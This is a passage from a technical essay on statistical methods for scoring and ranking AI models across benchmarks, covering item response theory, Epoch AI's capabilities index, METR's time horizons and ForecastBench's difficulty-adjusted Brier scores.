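$$\sum_i y_{mi} = \sum_i \sigma(\theta_m - b_i).$$

The left side is the number of items the model passed, and the right side is the number the formula predicts. If all models took the same items, the right side is the same increasing function of ability for each model, so a model that passed more items gets a higher ability estimate, and models that passed the same number get the same estimate. The one-parameter model therefore ranks models exactly as raw accuracy does.

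With complete data, a model's estimated ability depends on how many items it passed, not on which ones. Suppose a test has two easy items with difficulty −1 and two hard ones with difficulty 1. A model that passes only the two easy items has an estimated ability of 0, and so does a model that passes only the two hard ones. Any three passes give an ability of about 1.35. The adjustment for difficulty therefore gives no extra credit for passing hard items, though people often expect it to.

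The one-parameter model also can't determine which of models A and B from the earlier example is better. When fitted to complete results on either the 80/20 or the 50/50 set, it ranks A and B in the same order as their raw scores on that set, so the evaluator still has to choose the target mix.

METR's time horizons illustrate the point on real data. METR uses a similar logistic formula, in which a task's difficulty is the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Every model attempts every task, so the total score should nearly determine the estimated horizon. Lewis found that raising 10 to a multiple of the raw score gives much the same horizons as METR's item-level method, and that the horizon doubles with about every 6 points of raw score.

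The right side of the condition differs between models only if they took different items, as F and G did. A model that passes half of a hard set can then have a higher ability than one that passes 70% of an easy set. When every model takes every item, only a change to the formula can alter the ranking.

### Slopes and guessing

The usual change is to give each item a slope $a$ as well as a difficulty, which makes the two-parameter model:

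$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

An item's slope measures how sharply it separates models with ability near its difficulty. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above the item's difficulty passes 95% of the time and a model one unit below passes 5% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%.

The condition for the best-fitting ability becomes

$$\sum_i a_i\, y_{mi} = \sum_i a_i\, P_{mi}.$$

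With complete data, models now rank by the sum of the slopes of the items they passed. Suppose a test has three items with slopes of 2, 0.5 and 0.5. A model that passes only the first has a total of 2, and a model that passes only the other two has a total of 1, so the model with fewer passes ranks higher. An item's difficulty still doesn't affect its weight.

Weighting items by slope reduces the influence of flawed items. If an item has a wrong answer key, or if models pass it mostly by luck, strong models will do no better on it than weak ones. Its estimated slope will be near zero, so it will barely affect the ranking, whereas in raw accuracy it counts as much as any other item.

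Guessing can also get its own parameter. On a four-option question, even a very weak model passes about a quarter of the time, but the formulas above predict a chance that falls toward zero. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, use a version with four parameters:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big).$$

The guessing parameter $c$ is the lowest chance of passing, and $d$ is the highest, which is below 1 if an item has a flaw that sometimes makes even the best models fail. If $c$ is 0.25 and $d$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes 62.5% of the time.

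Zhou, Huang and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of 12 models on 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. They estimated the parameters with a neural network, which correctly predicted 80% of the results they had held back, compared with 72% for the best traditional estimation method using the same formula. The items' difficulties rarely exceeded 1, while the strongest models had abilities above 3. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the same items would separate current ones even less.

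### Reordering on Humanity's Last Exam

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, 2026) shows how much slopes can change a ranking. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, which its creators filtered so that the models of the time could not reliably answer them. Sharma and colleagues ran 29 models on the text-only multiple-choice questions. They dropped 85 items that every model failed and fitted the two-parameter model to the other 428.

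The researchers counted the missing results, fewer than 1% of the total, as failures, so the data were complete. A one-parameter model would therefore have reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly. The two-parameter abilities had a rank correlation of 0.857 with raw accuracy, which for 29 models corresponds to a typical shift of about four and a half places.

The correlation shows that weighting matters, but not that the new order is better. Each slope rests on only 29 results, and if an item happens to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones almost perfectly, its estimated slope can grow without limit. The median slope was 1.49, but between 14% and 26% of the items had slopes above 5, depending on the random starting values. Sharma and colleagues capped these slopes at 5 only after the fit, so the ability estimates appear to depend on the larger values, and a minority of items may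 account for much of the reordering. GPT-4o's estimated ability was unusually low and had a wide interval, which they attribute to unstable estimation. The top-ranked models stayed the same across starting points.

The fit also had no guessing parameter, although every item was multiple choice and the average item had a pass rate of only 17%. Lucky passes by weak models lower an item's estimated slope, so the method partly compensates, but it can't separate lucky passes on hard items from real ones.

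Item response theory also shows how precisely a test measures at each level of ability. The information that a test provides at ability $\theta$ is

$$I(\theta) = \sum_i a_i^2\, P_i(\theta)\,\big(1 - P_i(\theta)\big),$$

and the standard error of an ability estimate is about $1/\sqrt{I(\theta)}$. An item adds most when its slope is high and the model's chance of passing is near 50%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the information peaked at an ability of −0.35, toward the upper end of the range that held most of the models, and dropped sharply above 0, where only the two or three strongest models lay. The estimates are therefore imprecise at the very top, where readers of a leaderboard tend to look first.

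### From items to benchmarks

Developers seldom publish item-level results, which limits these methods to a few benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid the problem by treating each whole benchmark as a single item that gives partial credit. Their formula for the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big).$$

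$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The slope depends on how much a benchmark's items vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small improvement takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, the score rises slowly over a wide range of capability. The logistic curve only approximates this rise, because the average of many items' curves is not usually logistic.

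Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models provide few links between benchmarks. To fix the scale, they set the difficulty of the benchmark WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1.

On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. Capability also predicted METR's time horizons. A straight-line fit of the logarithm of the time horizon against capability had an $R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same test was 0.62. These results show that one number can summarize a good deal about models that took different benchmarks. The formula still misses some specialization, since Claude models did better than predicted on a coding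 benchmark and worse on an image-based one.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI turned this work into a public index that it updates as new scores arrive. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses the same formula as the paper but a different fitting procedure. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian procedure, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. The published capability is the average of those values, and the published interval covers the middle 90% of them.

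A score lies between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI models it with a beta distribution, which covers that range. If the formula predicts a score of $\mu$, the real score varies around it with a standard deviation of

$$2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)},$$

where $\sigma_b$ is the noise of benchmark $b$ at a predicted score of 50%. With $\sigma_b = 0.1$, the standard deviation is 10 points at a predicted score of 50% and 6 points at 90%. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so the program first moves such scores to 0.001 or 0.999.

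A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalization. Once it qualifies, all its scores count, including those near 0 or 1. The rule ensures that each model has several scores on the steep parts of the curves, where a score gives the most information about capability.

During the fit, Epoch AI sets the sum of the difficulties to 0 and the geometric mean of the slopes to 1. Afterward it stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Because these two values are fixed, they have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The program refits everything when new data arrive, so a model's number can change slightly even if its own scores have not.

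Epoch AI uses two benchmarks to explain how slopes affect scores. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 is 5.4 points below both. On WeirdML it should score $\sigma(-0.08 \times 5.4) \approx 39\%$. On ARC-AGI the same calculation gives 24%, but Epoch AI lists 25%, presumably because it uses an unrounded slope.

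| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI looks harder to a user of the first model and easier to a user of the third. In the one-parameter model, the curves of two items never cross, so the order of difficulty is the same for every AI model. When slopes differ, the curves cross, and a benchmark's difficulty is only the capability at which a model scores 50%.

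Slopes also determine how precisely a score measures capability. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, converts scores into capabilities on Epoch AI's scale. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% would imply a capability of 161.6 ± 0.75, and a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The curve is almost flat near the top, so a small error in the score there becomes a large error in capability. The post assumes the same noise at every score, which it notes is inaccurate near 0% and 100%. In Epoch AI's formula, noise shrinks near those extremes, so the uncertainty at 95% would be about 2.3 times that at 50%, rather than more than 5 times.

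### Overlap and new benchmarks

The scale depends on which models connect the benchmarks, because four fifths of the table is empty. A model helps link two benchmarks only if it has informative scores on both. A score of 0% on one of them shows that the benchmark is well above the model's capability, but gives little information about how far above.

Adding benchmarks therefore doesn't always improve a scale. Anthropic's own version of the index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to online notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's internal data is so sparsely connected to the public data that its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

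New benchmarks are the hardest to place on the scale because their creators design them to be beyond the abilities of the best current models. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones. Few models have done well on these benchmarks, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

Suppose the best available model has a capability of 150 on Epoch AI's scale and scores 5% on a new benchmark. The log-odds of 5% are −2.94, so the benchmark's difficulty must be $150 + 2.94/\alpha_b$, where $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. The difficulty is 164 if the slope is 0.21 and 187 if it is 0.08. This 23-point difference is larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

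Scores from weaker models barely help to determine whether the slope is steep or shallow. A model with a capability of 145 should score 1.8% if the slope is steep and 3.4% if it is shallow, a difference of less than one item on a 50-item benchmark. A stronger model would help more, because at a capability of 155 the predicted scores are 13% for the steep slope and 7% for the shallow one.

This explains why the difficulty is so uncertain. The upward error probably has to do with how the program handles uncertain slopes. Ho and colleagues added a penalty on large parameter values to keep the fit stable, and Lewis notes that the penalty pulls slopes toward zero. A lower slope puts the 50% point further above the models tested. Their difficulty estimates should therefore be least reliable for the benchmarks that developers of the newest models most like to cite, but should improve once some models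 score well above the floor.

### Passing scores between models and items

Some evaluators want an adjustment that rewards success on hard items without assuming a curve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose one in *EIP*. Their method, Empirical Interaction Propagation, is modeled on PageRank, which ranked web pages by the links pointing to them. It gives each item a difficulty score and each model a competency score, and repeatedly updates each set of scores from the other.

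In one round, every model divides its competency equally among the items it failed, and an item's difficulty is the total it receives. Every item then divides its difficulty equally among the models that passed it, and a model's competency is the total it receives. In symbols,

$$\pi_q \propto \sum_{m\ \text{failed}\ q} \frac{\pi_m}{F(m)}, \qquad \pi_m \propto \sum_{q\ \text{passed by}\ m} \frac{\pi_q}{S(q)},$$

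where $F(m)$ is the number of items model $m$ failed and $S(q)$ is the number of models that passed item $q$. Failures by strong models make an item hard, and passes on hard items make a model strong. In every round, each item and model also gets a small fixed share of score, which guarantees that the rounds settle on a single answer.

A small example shows how this differs from item response theory. Three models take four items. The first passes items 1 and 3, the second passes items 1 and 2, and the third passes items 2 and 4. All three start with a competency of 1/3. Ignoring the fixed share, items 1 and 2 get a difficulty of 1/6 each because only one model failed each, and items 3 and 4 get 1/3 each because two models failed each. The first and third models then get a competency of 5/12, and the second gets 1/6. The one-parameter model would give all three the same ability.

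| Method, with complete data | Credit for passing an item | Order of models |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | The same for every item | By number of passes |
| One-parameter model | The same for every item | By number of passes |
| Two-parameter model | The item's slope | By total slope of the items passed |
| EIP | The item's difficulty score, split among the models that passed it | By total credit |

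Zhang and colleagues ran EIP on 30 models and 35,550 items from six benchmarks. EIP's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.849 with the accuracy ranking, which means that about 33 of the 435 pairs of models switched order. Most changes were between neighbors, but in one larger change, Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20.2% accuracy, overtook DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which had 30.5%. Qwen2-0.5B had passed 5.5% of the hard items and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite 2.4%.

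Zhang and colleagues interpret such cases as evidence that accuracy hides a model's strength on hard items, but luck could also explain them. About 64% of the items come from three multiple-choice benchmarks, and EIP has no guessing parameter. If only one model passes a hard item, that model receives the item's entire difficulty score, even if it guessed. A weak model that guesses on thousands of questions will collect some of these scores.

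The item difficulties are EIP's better result. They agreed with the consensus of 20 human judges 90% of the time, compared with 50% for the one-parameter model and 51% for the two-parameter model. One reason may be that EIP uses which models failed an item, and so can separate items with the same number of failures. Such ties are common because, with 30 models, the number of failures can take only 29 values once items that every model passed or every model failed are removed, so thousands of items tie.

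EIP is less useful for models that took different tests. Zhang and colleagues treat every result other than a pass as a failure, so an item that a model never saw would count against that model. The method would need to change before it could link benchmarks as item response theory does.

### Whether the intervals mean anything

People use capability scales to claim that progress is steady or speeding up, or that one release was a bigger step than another. These claims require an interval scale, on which equal differences in score represent equal differences in the quantity being measured. Celsius is an interval scale because a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the scores has meaning.

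Lewis argues that the intervals in Epoch AI's index come from the assumed logistic curve, not from measurements of the models. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit of capability.

A change of variables makes the objection concrete. Define $C' = e^{C}$ and $D' = e^{D}$. The formula for a score then becomes

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C - D)\big) = \frac{(C')^{\alpha_b}}{(C')^{\alpha_b} + (D')^{\alpha_b}}.$$

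The two versions predict the same score for every model on every benchmark, so no set of results can favor one over the other. If $C$ rises in a straight line over time, $C'$ rises exponentially.

In the one-parameter logistic model, a unit of ability has a fixed meaning in log-odds, since each unit multiplies the odds of passing any item by about 2.7. Lewis accepts that this is a real interval scale, though it measures success at answering benchmark questions and may not be proportional to the capability people care about. When the model includes slopes, the effect of a unit on the odds varies with the slope. For example, five points on Epoch AI's scale multiply a model's odds by about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI.

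Lewis's second argument is that benchmarks change along with the models they measure, because their creators design them to separate the models available at the time. The fit can distinguish the two changes only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from shifting and stretching. If the shapes can differ, the results determine only the order of the models.

Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models' capabilities rose by 0.35 units a year before spring 2024 and by 0.69 afterward. A shift in what the scale measures could have produced some of this apparent acceleration. Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, and many of them test reasoning, which the new models of that period were especially good at. Lewis calls this argument far from conclusive, because the fit may have accounted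 for the steeper slopes correctly.

Epoch AI takes the opposite view of the intervals. Its FAQ describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but acknowledges that other things people care about may not be linear in its units. A comparison in the 2025 paper doesn't fit this view well. The paper estimated the gap from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, although many people had found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made that step seem smaller, or that there was too little data on early models. Lewis's explanation is that the intervals don't measure impressiveness.

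Lewis concedes that the order of the models stays largely the same. Other reasonable curves would change the details but not the broad picture. Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data about equally well ($R^2$ of 0.868 against 0.864). The index also correlates at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order.

Anyone who wants only to rank models, or to predict a model's score on a test it hasn't taken, can therefore accept most of the objection. Replacing $C$ with $C'$ changes neither the ranking nor any predicted score. Linking doesn't need true intervals either, but it can depend on the curve. If F beats H on set 1 and H beats G on set 2, then F ranks above G under any curve that rises with ability, as long as one ability is enough to describe the models. If F and G both beat H, as in the earlier example, their order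 depends on how far each is ahead, and the curve determines that. The logistic curve made them equal, but a straight line puts G ahead, because F leads H by 15 points on set 1 and G leads H by 23 points on set 2.

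## Scoring against a reference performer

A capability of 150 on Epoch AI's scale is meaningful only because Epoch AI assigned that number to GPT-5. Other evaluators compare a model with a reference that readers already understand, such as human performance, chance or a market price. For example, solving 40% of a set of tasks is a poor result if professionals solve 90% of them but an excellent one if they solve 10%.

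Unlike comparisons between models, scoring against a reference performer can show whether a model does a job as well as the staff, or whether its forecasts are better than a publicly available price. Evaluators can also use the reference performer's scores to adjust for differences in difficulty when comparing models that took different tests, even if those models share no items. This adjustment works only if the items that are harder for the reference performer are harder for the models by the same amount.

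### Scores between two reference points

Three older formulas place a raw score $S$ between two reference results:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{S - L}{U - L}.$$

| Formula | Result that counts as 0 ($L$) | Result that counts as 1 ($U$) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction for guessing | Guessing at random | A perfect score |
| Human-normalised score | Acting at random | A human player |
| Skill score | A reference forecast | A perfect forecast |

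The correction for guessing comes from multiple-choice exams. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the items and guesses blindly on the rest, each of which has $k$ options. Its score is $S = K + (1-K)/k$, and solving for $K$ gives the formula above with $L = 1/k$ and $U = 1$. A score of 50% becomes 33% on a test with four options and 44% on a test with ten. The correction can't reorder models on a single test because it applies the same increasing linear function to every score. It matters when averaging tests with different numbers of options. It also overestimates the knowledge of a model that rules out two of four options and guesses between the others.

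Human-normalised scores come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2015, researchers at DeepMind used them to compare a learning program with a professional games tester on 49 Atari games, whose points are in unrelated units. The program's gain over random play is divided by the human's gain over random play, so the percentage can be very large for a game in which the human barely did better than chance. If a program reaches 600%, 20% and 10% of the human level in three games, its median is 20% but its mean is 210%, although it is far worse than the human at two of the three.

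Skill scores come from weather forecasting, where the usual measure of error is the Brier score. If $f$ is the forecast probability of an event, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the Brier score is $(f - o)^2$. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. If the true probability is $p$, the expected score is

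$$\mathrm{E}\big[(f-o)^2\big] = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second term, which no amount of skill can remove, is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 10% chance. An average Brier score therefore depends heavily on the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) compared seven models and found that the question accounted for 85.2% of the variance in Brier scores and the model for 0.5%, though seven models are too few to estimate the model's share precisely.

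The skill score is $1 - B/B_{\text{ref}}$, where $B$ is the forecaster's average Brier score and $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference's. The result can be very different if the evaluator computes a skill score for each question and then averages them. Suppose the reference is a market that gives two events chances of 90% and 20%, a forecaster gives them 80% and 50%, and both events happen. The market's Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.64, and the forecaster's are 0.04 and 0.25. Dividing the averages gives a skill score of 0.55. The separate skill scores are −3 and 0.61, which average −1.2. The first is so low because its denominator is only 0.01.

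Subtracting the reference's error avoids this problem. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the Brier score of the median of the 11 preceding forecasts, each from a different person. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the average Brier score of all the tested systems on the question. When two forecasters answer the same questions, the reference cancels, leaving the ordinary paired difference between their errors. The choice of reference does affect comparisons across different questions and the level of a score.

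The ideal reference is the true probability, which is available only in an artificial setting. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) uses questions about simulated worlds and scores models by their excess Brier score. The models averaged about 0.14, which is worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which would have scored below 0.10.

### Human working time as a unit of difficulty

METR's time horizon uses people to measure how hard each task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an AI model several times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

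$$P = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big), \qquad \frac{P}{1-P} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, and $\beta$ is the slope of the model's curve. The chance of success is 50% when $t = h$, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. The fit gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in that note, with a slope of roughly 0.6. On a task that takes a person 6 hours, the formula gives odds of $2^{0.6} \approx 1.5$, or a 60% chance of success. The 80% time horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is $12 \times (1/4)^{1/0.6}$, or about 1.2 hours.

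A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. It doesn't mean that the model passes each 12-hour task half the time. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

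This method uses a familiar unit and a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models under test. METR also fits each model's curve separately, so adding a new model leaves the others' horizons unchanged, whereas Epoch AI refits its whole index. The method's weaknesses are that its results depend on the choice of tasks, the accuracy of the human times, and the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of time.

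#### The revisions of 2026

In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. The estimated horizon of GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes, while the estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, to 3.6 minutes. Costa found that gaps between systems widened in this revision. The estimated doubling time of horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The suite now had 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and used estimates for the others.

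In March, METR corrected a mistake in the fit. A penalty on steep slopes had flattened every curve, and removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The same note shows that a strong model's horizon is sensitive to the shape of the curve. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the new results were strictly better. This happens because a few failures on very short tasks flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Giving all models the same slope predicted held-out results best.

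Human completion times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. METR probably overestimated the length of the longest tasks in its suite the most, which would inflate the time horizons of the strongest models. One correction lowered frontier models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

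By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next major update, was published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A time horizon requires each task to end in clear success or failure, which is harder to define for open-ended work.

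#### Is a tenfold increase always the same size?

On METR's plot, the distance from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether the two steps add equal difficulty. They used METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and replaced $\ln t$ in the formula with a curve $f(t)$ that was the same for all models and could take any rising shape. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Tasks that take people 20 minutes are therefore barely harder for AI models than tasks that take 3, and the first tenfold step adds much less difficulty than the second.

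Their version predicted results on held-out task families better than METR's on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They also plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time. After rescaling, those abilities were almost identical to the time horizons from the straight-line method. METR's plot is therefore a good record of ability on this suite, but its labels in minutes are misleading for the flat stretch. The relationship may not stay straight for tasks longer than the current ones.

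Horizons also don't transfer between benchmarks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR's formula to a collection of mathematical programming problems. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of that benchmark only, because they depend on the human baseline and the kind of problem.

### ForecastBench's two adjustments

ForecastBench uses a reference performer to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *ForecastBench*, which compares AI models with human forecasters. Half of the questions in each round come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and a program generates the other half from data series, for example on whether an interest rate will rise. The two halves count equally. The first leaderboard ranked forecasters by plain Brier scores, which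 the operators later replaced with difficulty-adjusted ones.

The dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty from the forecasters themselves. The method is called two-way fixed effects. It models the Brier score of forecaster $f$ on question $q$ as

$$B_{fq} = \alpha_f + \gamma_q + e_{fq},$$

where $\alpha_f$ is the forecaster's effect, $\gamma_q$ is the question's effect and $e_{fq}$ is what remains. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) writes the adjusted score for a question as $B_{fq} - \gamma_q + \bar{\gamma}$, where $\bar{\gamma}$ is the average difficulty, which keeps the result on the familiar scale.

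Suppose human forecasters scored 0.10 in round 1, and a new model scored 0.16 in round 2. A third forecaster took part in both rounds and scored 0.15 and then 0.20. The method treats this 0.05 increase as the added difficulty of round 2 and subtracts it from the new model's score. The result is 0.11 on the scale of round 1, so the humans lead by 0.01 instead of 0.06. This is linking, with a difference in Brier scores in place of the logistic curve, and it assumes that the third forecaster was equally good in both rounds. That assumption can fail for an AI model, because its knowledge gets older and its scores may worsen even if the questions stay equally hard. To limit this problem, the benchmark doesn't use a model to estimate difficulty more than a year after its training data end.

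For market questions, the tournament leaderboard uses the market's own Brier score as the difficulty. If $m$ is the market price on the day forecasts are due, the adjusted score before adding back the average is $(f-o)^2 - (m-o)^2$. In expectation this equals

$$(f-p)^2 - (m-p)^2.$$

The unavoidable term $p(1-p)$ cancels, and the score is negative if the forecaster is closer to the truth than the market. This is the strongest argument for subtraction. No other forecaster's results enter the calculation, so a question's difficulty never changes once the outcome is known. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a study of the benchmark's public data and code, checked this over five days in August. None of the 2,987 market-question difficulties changed on the tournament leaderboard, but all of them changed on a second leaderboard, which estimates the difficulty of market questions by two-way fixed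 effects.

#### What a score of zero means

A forecaster who submits the due-date price gets an adjusted score of zero. Copying the price from the tournament prompt doesn't achieve this, because that price is from ten days earlier. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the older price had an average Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A forecaster who copies the older price therefore scores about 0.008 worse than zero on average.

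Models often copy the market prices they are given. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price and found 442 significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better. The two that came closest to being significantly better were a system from the company Cassi AI, at −0.0220 (interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the median of the superforecasters, at −0.0173 (interval −0.0354 to −0.0016).

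Putting the reference in the prompt can raise a score without showing forecasting ability. The benchmark's operators ran their baseline models with and without the market price, and the median score rose from 51.5 to 68.1 on a scale where always answering 50% gives 50. Even with the price, the median was slightly below the 70.9 that submitting the price unchanged would have scored.

#### The simulation

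The Forecasting Research Institute tested its method on simulated forecasters, whose true skill it knew. Each scoring method produced a ranking, and the Institute measured how well that ranking agreed with the true one. Dominus gives these rank correlations from the Institute's methodology document:

| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
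| Peer Score, a comparison with other forecasters on the same question | 0.81 |
| A version of the Brier skill score | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

The gap between the first and last rows is good evidence that some adjustment is needed when forecasters answer different questions. The smaller gaps between the three adjusted scores depend more on how the Institute built the simulation. The method's weak point is that a question's difficulty for the market can differ from its difficulty for forecasters. Some of the simulated scenarios varied the size of this difference, but only the benchmark's real data can show how large it is.

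### How the adjustment performs on real data

The method is hard to apply to the superforecasters. Thirty-nine of them made a single set of forecasts in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions now have outcomes. AI entries have answered up to 3,076 market questions from other rounds.

#### A score that fell without new forecasts

In March 2026, the leaderboard switched to the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define as $100 \times (1 - \sqrt{B})$ in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. They first described the index as strictly proper, meaning that honest forecasts always earn the best expected score. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that the square root breaks this guarantee. The ranking is unaffected, because the leaderboard takes the square root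 after averaging.

For market questions, $B$ is the adjusted score plus $C$, the average market error over all questions in the pool. That average changes as more questions resolve. Between April and August 2026, $C$ rose by 36.9% because the newly resolved questions were harder for the market. The superforecasters' forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same, but their published index fell by 4.7 points.

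| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average market error $C$ | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading AI system's adjusted score | about 0.002 | −0.022 |
| Leading AI system's published index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

The April AI system's adjusted score can be calculated from its published index and the value of $C$. The best AI score improved by about 0.024, which is more than the superforecasters' whole margin over the market, while the humans' score did not change. The index makes it look as if the AI side gained less than a point and the humans got worse. On any single date, $C$ is the same for everyone, so the ranking is correct. The index misleads only when a reader compares numbers from different dates. Comparing the gaps between scores across dates is also misleading,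 because the square root makes the same difference in Brier score look smaller when $C$ is larger. Publishing the adjusted score would avoid both problems.

#### Whether subtraction removes too much

Subtracting the market's error assumes that when the market's error on a question is larger by some amount, a forecaster's error is larger by the same amount. Write $\lambda$ for the actual increase in a forecaster's error per unit of market error. Two equally good forecasters who answered different sets of questions will then differ in adjusted score by

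$$-(1-\lambda)(\bar{\gamma}_A - \bar{\gamma}_B),$$

where $\bar{\gamma}_A$ and $\bar{\gamma}_B$ are the market's average errors on the two sets. Subtraction is neutral if $\lambda$ is 1, or if both sets were equally hard for the market. Dominus estimated $\lambda$ for the average forecaster at 0.67. Subtraction therefore over-corrects by about a third, which favors whoever answered the harder questions.

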